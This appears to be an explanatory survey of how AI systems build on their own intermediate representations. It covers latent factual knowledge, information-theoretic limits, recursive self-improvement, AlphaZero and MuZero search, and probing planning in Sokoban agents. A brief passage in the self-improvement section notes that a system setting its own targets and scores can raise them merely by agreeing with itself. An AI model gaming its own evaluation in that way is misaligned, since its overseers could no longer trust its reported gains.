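# How learned AI systems use and build on their own intermediate representations

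## The idea and the terms needed to test it

An intermediate representation is anything an AI system produces between its input and its final output and can use later. Examples include the numbers that pass through a neural network, a chess program's estimate of which side is ahead, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, and the practice problems that some models now create for themselves. Most systems discard nearly all of these representations after producing their final output.

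AI researchers have repeatedly speculated that a system could do much more with its own intermediate representations. A trained network holds more knowledge than its outputs show. If the system could consult that knowledge, work out what follows from it, keep the results and build on them, it might go on improving for a long time without new data. Working systems already do parts of this, but other parts face an old objection from information theory. Telling these parts apart requires some terminology.

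### Networks, language models and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at one layer, for one position in the input or one moment in time, is called a hidden state or activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, which is the difference between the final output and a target. The hidden states take whatever form helps reduce that error, not one that a person designed, so researchers have to investigate what information they contain. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden states.

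A language model is a network that works on text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so each token it writes becomes part of its next input.

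Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its actions. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at an arithmetic problem and three are correct. Those three get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and training makes the successful attempts slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or next word. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy. Many systems also learn to predict how well their current attempt will turn out. This prediction, called a value estimate, lets a chess program assess a position without playing the game to its end.

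The system needs a verifier to decide which attempts were good. This can be a game's rules, a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model, or the model itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They reserve it for checkers with guarantees and call the less dependable ones judges. In their reading of the literature, self-improvement is strongest where the checking is most reliable, and weakest where a model assesses its own work unaided.

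### Knowledge that the outputs do not show

The speculation depends on a premise that researchers can measure. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They drew 1,000 answers per question and scored them in two ways, using the model's output probabilities and using a probe on its hidden states. They then measured how often each method scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The probe ranked the answers better in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%, though the gap ranged from 14% in one model to 57% in another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

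That result is striking, but the probe was trained to tell right answers from wrong ones on about 2,000 questions with known answers. Those labels are outside information, meaning information used in the process that the model did not supply.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in much larger models without looking inside them. It tested the models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could complete the original passage, which is a generous test because the surrounding text is a strong cue. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. The paper concludes that future gains may come less from larger models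 than from better use of what models already hold, which is the modest form of the speculation.

There are really three claims here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest version of the idea is that a system can use its own intermediate results while it works on a task. This is well established. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traces the benefit to two causes. Writing extra tokens gives the network more steps of computation, and recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to reach. Inventing facts along the way makes the final answer worse. None of this changes the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same place.

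A stronger claim is that the system can train on such results, so that the gain lasts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without written reasoning, then tested them on facts that had not appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% or so. One model went from 21% to 34% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the original had with 16 or 32, but most of the difference disappeared when both had 256 attempts. Training had made correct answers that the original model rarely gave more likely, and had added few or no new ones.

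In that experiment, the most useful training questions were those the original model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the gain, because the model still occasionally produced a correct answer during training and the reward reinforced it. The training achieved little on SimpleQA, a test so hard that the models hardly ever produced a right answer. The rewards came from a judge model that had access to the correct answers, so this too was an open loop.

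The strongest claim is that the system can use its gains to improve the process that produces them. A better model would then write better training problems or training code, and gain more from the next round than from the last. This is the claim behind talk of runaway progress, and the results on factual recall provide no evidence for or against it.

### Where new information comes from

The main objection is short. Let W stand for some facts about the world, X for the data that a model has learned from, and Y for anything the model later makes out of X, whether an essay or a million practice problems. The data processing inequality states that

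I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve what the data reveal about the world, or lose some of it, but it cannot add to it. If nothing in the training text bears on the birthday of a certain baker in Lyon, the model can go over its notes for a century and get no closer. Randomness does not help. Rolling dice inside the loop changes what the model tries, but the dice have no connection with the baker.

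*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) specifies that the inequality applies only to a closed loop. Once a proof checker, a game engine or a person who knows the answers takes part, Y depends on something besides X, and the limit no longer applies in that form.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had put the same point as a practical question four years earlier, in a comment on harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022). The post describes a model that repeatedly writes short stories and trains on the best of them, and argues that the quality of the filter that selects the stories limits how much the model can improve. Gwern considered the filter secondary and thought the main question for any such scheme was "where is new information coming from?"

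How much a system can learn without new outside data depends on the subject. Good play in Go follows entirely from the rules, so a program that has them can keep learning by trying moves and seeing who wins, as long as it has the computing power. The gender of French nouns is a convention. "Table" is feminine and "bureau" (desk) is masculine because French speakers use them that way, and a model that picked up no hint of this in training cannot work it out by reasoning.

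Yet OpenAI had once improved a small model's French by training it on translations from a larger one, and Gwern had to explain why that worked, given that the translations contained very little French for the small model to learn from. Gwern's explanation was that the small model could already more or less translate but didn't reliably identify translation as the task, and training on the examples fixed this. Gwern gave the same account of a model that answers a question twenty times and trains on the majority answer. This training adds no information, but it makes good behaviors more likely and bad ones less likely, which later researchers call sharpening. Gwern called it "a trick that only works once", but allowed that a few more rounds might bring minor improvements.

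This argument rested on examples rather than an experiment, but the pass@k results of Yang and colleagues seem to fit it closely. Gwern also saw that the contrast is less sharp than it first appears. A program unsure of one rule of Go, such as the number of points White receives for moving second, could practise under every plausible version and then ask a person which one applies. That short answer from outside would let the program use a great deal of skill it had computed for itself. Much of science may work this way, with long stretches of working out between a few decisive observations.

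Go is still a puzzle for information theory. A perfect reasoner could in principle work out every good move from the rules, so by the inequality a program that discovers one has learned nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that the theory measures the wrong thing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with the rules and no human games, and ended with superhuman skill and megabytes of learned weights. The classical measures count that as almost no information because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited computing power, having the trained weights is very different from having only a description of AlphaZero, because producing the weights takes thousands of hours of computation.

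*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates usable information with an intercepted message in code. In the classical sense, the message carries a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but it is worthless until somebody decrypts it. Decryption makes the contents usable without adding anything to the message.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Among all programs that can predict some data within a time limit T, they pick the program P\* that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits still needed to specify the data with its help. The length of P\* is the data's epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much computing can extract. The remaining bits are what still looks random to that observer. By this measure, computation can create information, though it doesn't always. The researchers took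 rows of 64 cells, each on or off, updated them 48 times by one of three simple rules, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The programs for the three rules were nearly identical and took the same amount of computation to run. Under one rule, the models learned everything there was to learn almost immediately. Under another, they made no progress because the output was effectively noise. Under the third, they kept improving as training went on.

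So a system that works on its own results may find a great deal of structure or none, and that structure need not be useful for any particular task. The reply also does not overturn the objection, because the inequality still holds for facts about the world that the data do not imply, such as the baker's birthday. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) sensibly combine the reply and the objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, where information theory sets a limit on what a system can learn and computation determines how much of that a finite system can reach. The limit is very high for a board game, but a model that has read enough French may already be close to it for French nouns.

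### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of a machine that designs its own successor dates back to at least 1962, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested educating an intelligent machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote the version of the argument that lasted in 1965, in a paragraph quoted in full by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later made the subject central to AI safety research. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

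*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a rigorous version of this idea. The machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more success than leaving the code alone. If it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher, so the machine can also improve the way it finds improvements. Leaving the code alone would let the searcher keep looking for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

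Because it requires proof, a Gödel machine must pass over every improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some improvements are unprovable in principle, and many more are unprovable in the time available. Today's systems don't require proof. They try a change, measure the result and keep the change if it scores well. This is far more practical, but whether the kept changes are real improvements depends entirely on how good the measurement is.

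In 2026 the term has become more common and its meaning looser. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to a possible future stage of "closing the loop", in which agents build and train new models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company wanted lawmakers to think about the subject before they began hearing the phrase regularly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), noting two essays from OpenAI on one day in November, said of the term, "it's their new AGI". Used this way, the term often means only that AI does much of the work of making the next AI.

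That can speed up research considerably without being recursive in Good's sense. As Zenil and colleagues point out, Good's feedback is second-order, meaning that greater capability has to improve the process that produces capability. A model that practises on programming exercises and ends up scoring ten points higher has improved itself. The improvement is recursive only if the new model, when it arranges the next round of practice, gets more out of that round than the old model would have. A rising score over many rounds does not settle this, because a fixed procedure that has not yet reached its limit would give the same curve. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*. They judge that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has yet shown unrestricted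 or reliably accelerating improvement.

Chen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. Such systems are much riskier to build, because a model that produces its own attempts, targets and scores can raise its scores just by becoming more consistent with itself. Some contact with an outside standard seems necessary, though perhaps not much. Zenil and colleagues show that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero from round to round and still keep a model from drifting, provided the corrections add up to enough over time. Nobody has measured how little is enough in practice.

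Five questions make claims of this kind testable, and they apply to a board-game program as well as to an agent that edits its own code:

- What does the system produce on the way to its answer: hidden states, value estimates, written reasoning, problems, code?
- How does it use that material, and does performance drop when researchers take the material away?
- Where does outside information enter, whether as rules, correct answers, the results of running a program, or another model's judgement?
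- Does the gain last once the task is over, in the weights or in some other store?
- Does the improver improve, so that the changed system is better than its predecessor at producing the next change?

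## How AlphaZero and MuZero search with their own estimates

DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. AlphaZero followed two months later and applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). For every position they examine, both programs produce a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Most of their strength comes from using these estimates many times before making a move, and then training on the result.

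### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that has four steps:

1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search explores what could happen next. In AlphaGo Zero it runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet, runs the network once on that position, and uses the value estimate to update every move on the path that led there.
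3. The search counts how often it tried each move from the current position. These counts, turned into proportions, are usually a much better guide to play than the priors. The program picks its move from them and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its priors move towards the search's proportions and its value estimates move towards the actual results. The new network then guides the searches in the next games.

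This pattern is known as expert iteration. A slow "expert", here the search, improves on a fast policy. The policy learns to imitate the expert, and the better policy then makes the expert stronger. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) place AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, in the same family.

At each position in a simulation, the search chooses the move *a* with the highest score:

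Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the prior for move a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average of the value estimates the search has found through the move, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits add up.

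### A small search by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, to which the network gives priors of 0.7 and 0.3. For simplicity, suppose also that every evaluation reached through A is 0.2 and every evaluation reached through B is 0.6, both from the point of view of the player to move. Let c be 1, and let Q be 0 for any move the search has not tried. On the first visit both scores are 0, and the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the higher prior.

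| Visit | Earlier visits to A | Earlier visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.42 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.82 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | B |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.76 | B |

The first three visits go to A because it has the higher prior. By the fourth, the exploration term for B has grown enough for the search to try B, and the search then keeps choosing B because its value is higher. After eight visits the counts are 3 for A and 5 for B, so the training target is 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. The network's value estimates have shifted the target towards B, even though its prior favoured A.

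In a real search, the values change as the simulations go deeper. B's average might start high and then fall when the search finds a strong reply by the opponent. The search averages the network's estimates, but it also uses the rules to work out which positions can follow and to get the exact result whenever a line reaches the end of the game.

Training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

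where z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the value estimate, π(a) is the search's proportion for each move and p(a) is the network's prior. The last term, in which θ stands for the weights and k is a small constant, discourages very large weights. Suppose the network valued the position above at 0.3 and the player went on to win. The first term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second would be about 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.66 if the network learned to output 0.375 and 0.625 by itself. In a later game, the search would start from those better priors and could spend its visits on something else.

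AlphaGo Zero uses randomness in two ways to avoid only repeating moves it already rates highly. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. It also mixes random noise into the priors for the current position so that any legal move may get a visit, though the search can still reject bad moves.

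### Strength with and without search

To measure how much the search added, Silver and colleagues had the network play alone, choosing whichever move had the highest prior. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network reached 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search and five seconds per move.

The lower figure, from a single pass through AlphaGo Zero's network, nearly matched the rating of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 and used search and 176 graphics processors. Training had put much of the benefit of millions of earlier searches into AlphaGo Zero's weights, so the gain lasts after the task is over.

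After 36 hours of training, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At 72 hours, after 4.9 million games against itself, it won the 100–0 match. A second version had a network twice as deep, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

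Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early, much later in its training.

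In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, so AlphaZero's estimates must have guided its search to far more useful positions. DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate network, and a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

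### MuZero's model of the game

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator to tell it what position follows each move. MuZero learns a substitute. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function h turns what the program has observed, such as a board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
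- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f produces the priors and the value estimate from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To look ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g repeatedly, while f supplies the estimates for a tree search much like AlphaZero's. Every position in the search tree after the first is a hidden state that MuZero computes from another hidden state. MuZero is therefore an unusually direct example of a system that builds on its own intermediate representations.

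In training, the program encodes the first position from a stretch of real play and applies g five times, using the actions it actually took. At each step, the predicted reward is compared with the real reward, the priors with the proportions from the search at that point, and the value with the eventual outcome. The hidden states only have to contain whatever helps with these three predictions, so they don't need to resemble the board or the screen.

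In board games the value target is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target combines real rewards over the next n steps with the search's own estimate of what comes after:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here u₁ to uₙ are the real rewards, ν is the search's estimate n steps later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MuZero therefore learns from targets that each combine its own estimate with real rewards from the game.

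MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Its search did not use the rules of the games, but it still learned from the rewards and results of the real game. In board games, it also got the legal moves for the current position from the real game.

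MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, goes back over its own old games. It runs the search again with the latest network and trains on the better targets that result. This extra computation lets the program learn more from the same recorded games, because the network has improved since they were last searched. With 200 million frames of play per game, Reanalyze reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of play.

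### How much the planning contributes

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether MuZero's results come from searching before each move by removing the search from different parts of the system. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They set the score of an untrained policy at 0 and that of the full MuZero at 100.

| Where the system used full search | Median score |
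|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead, to set training targets) | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and also during the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better targets to imitate and led the program into better situations to learn from. After training, the program performed almost as well on most tasks when it acted on its priors alone. The exceptions were Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and Go, where AlphaGo Zero was also much weaker without search.

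The search didn't need to be deep either. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and in many tasks too many simulations made the final policy worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero learned well in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. When they replaced its search-based training with a standard method that used no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, which suggests that even a small amount of search can produce a much better training signal.

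After training, MuZero's play in Go kept improving as its searches grew to 100 times the length of those used in training. Across the Atari games, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations. One likely reason is that errors build up when the program computes hidden states from other hidden states.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines those errors in 80 MuZero agents trained on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The study compared the rewards the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game would give. The predictions were accurate for a step or two and got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training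 badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

This is a serious limitation for a system meant to find better behaviour by planning. If a better policy does not score higher in the model, more search in the model will not find it. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers removed the priors, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search could find good actions when it used the real game as its model, but with the learned model it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole task.

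Restoring the priors helped, partly because they kept the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model was more accurate. As He and colleagues suggest, MuZero's model may be less useful as a simulator than as a richer way of representing values and policies. Their tasks were small, and the model evidently works much better in Go. But MuZero normally has strong priors to guide its search in Go too, so its success there is compatible with their results.

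A perfect model does not remove the difficulty. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the real simulator and a simple search that tried every action in turn without using the priors. Performance collapsed, apparently because the value estimates were unreliable for actions the agent rarely took and the search chose actions whose values were overestimated. In another test, agents trained on a few mazes had to play in unfamiliar ones. More search with the real simulator helped a little, but it could not make up for estimates learned on other mazes, and scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

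### Chess knowledge inside the network

The evidence suggests that AlphaZero's network contains something more organised than a vast number of unrelated habits. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's hidden states, although the program had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable from the hidden states at about the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

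Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, reasoning that whatever separated the two must be advanced. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's hidden states that satisfied

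v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the hidden state along the chosen line and z⁻ is the hidden state along a rejected one. Of all the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero. The result is a simple candidate for whatever the good plan had more of. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

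The researchers filtered out the useless candidates, which were the majority. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only directions that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did, and removed 27.1% of the rest. In the examples the study reports, brief training on well-chosen positions taught the early version as much about a concept as 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play training.

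Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Results rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

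In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work, and the sacrifice would have lost without it.

Only four players took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The result for the early version of AlphaZero is firmer because the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

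*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tests more directly whether the program uses such directions. The researchers found directions for known strategic themes and strengthened them in AlphaZero's hidden states while it solved puzzles on those themes. This could improve its choice of moves, and the directions that best captured a theme helped most. So the network held relevant knowledge that it was not fully using. However, people chose the themes and decided when to strengthen them. AlphaZero has no procedure for finding such a direction in its own hidden states and increasing its influence.

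### Why the loop keeps improving

A system that trains on its own judgements risks becoming more confident in its mistakes. AlphaZero avoids this by training its value estimates on game results, which are determined by the rules. If the network overrates a certain formation, its searches will favour moves that lead to it, and players who adopt it will lose more often than the value estimates predict. Training then lowers the estimates. The search also uses the rules to determine which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so it never considers impossible games.

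A computer can score a finished board instantly and without error, so no person had to assess any of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. Playing the games takes far more computation, and AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its own.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. In the bootstrapping discussion described earlier, harsimony pointed out that a beginner learns little from results if it always loses to a champion or always beats an opponent that moves at random. The outcome is predictable in both cases. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time at every level. Gwern replied that a program that always lost could still learn from the champion's moves, since each game would contain about 80 examples of excellent play. AlphaZero gets examples of this kind from its own search, which recommends a move in every position, even in games it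 goes on to lose.

Gwern noted that this improvement must eventually level off for a network of fixed size, unless the network is large enough to solve the game completely. A larger network can learn more of what the search finds, and AlphaGo Zero's strongest version had the deeper network.

Within that limit, a stronger network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search produces better training targets than the previous network could have obtained. This is a real but narrow case of the feedback that Good described, because the designers fix the search procedure, the loss and the size of the network. DeepMind went slightly further when it used the network from the three-day run to retune the search settings for the 40-day run, but the researchers decided what to tune and when.

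## How Sokoban agents plan in their hidden state

In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a search procedure like those built into AlphaZero and MuZero. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make a level impossible. Later researchers found plans for future pushes in the hidden states of such networks, tracked how the plans developed, and changed them. This is the most direct evidence that a system trained only by reinforcement learning can learn to make and use its own plans.

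### A network that runs three times per move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no simulator of the game and no separate model for predicting the next board. The agent received an image of the board and chose a direction. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

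The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. To update a square, the network combines the image with the previous numbers for that square and its neighbours. It does this three times before each move, and each round is called a tick:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Here iₜ is the encoded image of the board at move t, sₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous move, and f is one pass through the three layers, with the same weights each time. The network could therefore carry a half-finished plan from tick to tick and from move to move.

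After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. An earlier system that used a learned model of the game to imagine future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network ran more ticks before the board changed. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose hidden state did not follow the layout of the board, gained nothing from waiting.

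This evidence came only from behaviour. A network that does better with more time might be planning or refining a cruder rule of thumb.

### Reading the plan

To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and looked inside it. They used probes to predict two facts about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive
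- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

Each probe chose between five answers (up, down, left, right and never) using only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network must have already worked out much of the answer. The answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows across the board.

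The routes grew over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. The agent also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the following ticks, it replaced this plan with a longer route that avoided the problem. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the plans they read from it became steadily better at predicting its later actions.

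Even when nobody forces them to wait, these agents sometimes gain time by walking in a loop without touching a box. They usually do this near the start of a level, although every step reduces their reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the plan improved about 60% faster per step during these loops than at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the agents to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the team trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, these agents replaced many of their loops with standing still. Training therefore seems to have favoured the loops because they allow more computation before a push that the agent cannot undo.

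In the same study, making the agent wait six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, mostly by preventing it from pushing its first box too early. With more than 16 steps, the rate fell slightly.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the hidden state and observed what the agent did. Training a probe yields a vector w for each of its five answers, and adding that vector to the numbers for a square,

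g′ = g + w

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, of which the agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99% of trials, depending on which layer the researchers altered. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of trials. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the success rates were 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32% for random vectors. In the examples they examined, the rest of the decoded plan changed to match.

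These were simple, hand-made levels. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on difficult standard levels with a more precise method and got weaker results. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. Changing the agent's own planned path worked in only 7% of cases. The agent's path seems to follow largely from its plan for the boxes. If the researchers stopped interfering after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed that.

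### One plan, tick by tick

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan is visible without a probe. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, a strong value on a square represents a future move from that square. One channel, for example, is active wherever the agent will push a box to the right. The network clearly relies on this stored plan. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from earlier computation and let the network recompute them from the latest board, the solve rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 11%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41%.

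In a simplified example of how such a plan grows, a box stands on square 1 of a clear corridor and its target is square 6, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 5. The table shows the "push right" channel, assuming that a path grows by one square at each end per tick. The real network can extend a path faster because each tick passes through three layers.

| Tick | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
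|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | → | → | | → | → | |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | |

On the first tick, the image of the board activates the channel at the box and next to the target. On the second, one group of weights spreads the activation forwards from square 1 to square 2, where a box pushed right from square 1 would arrive, and another group spreads it backwards from square 5 to square 4. On the third tick, the two halves of the plan meet. Each tick uses only the board and the activations from the previous tick. Once the agent has pushed the box to square 2, the new image cancels the activation on square 1, and the rest of the plan stays in place for the next move.

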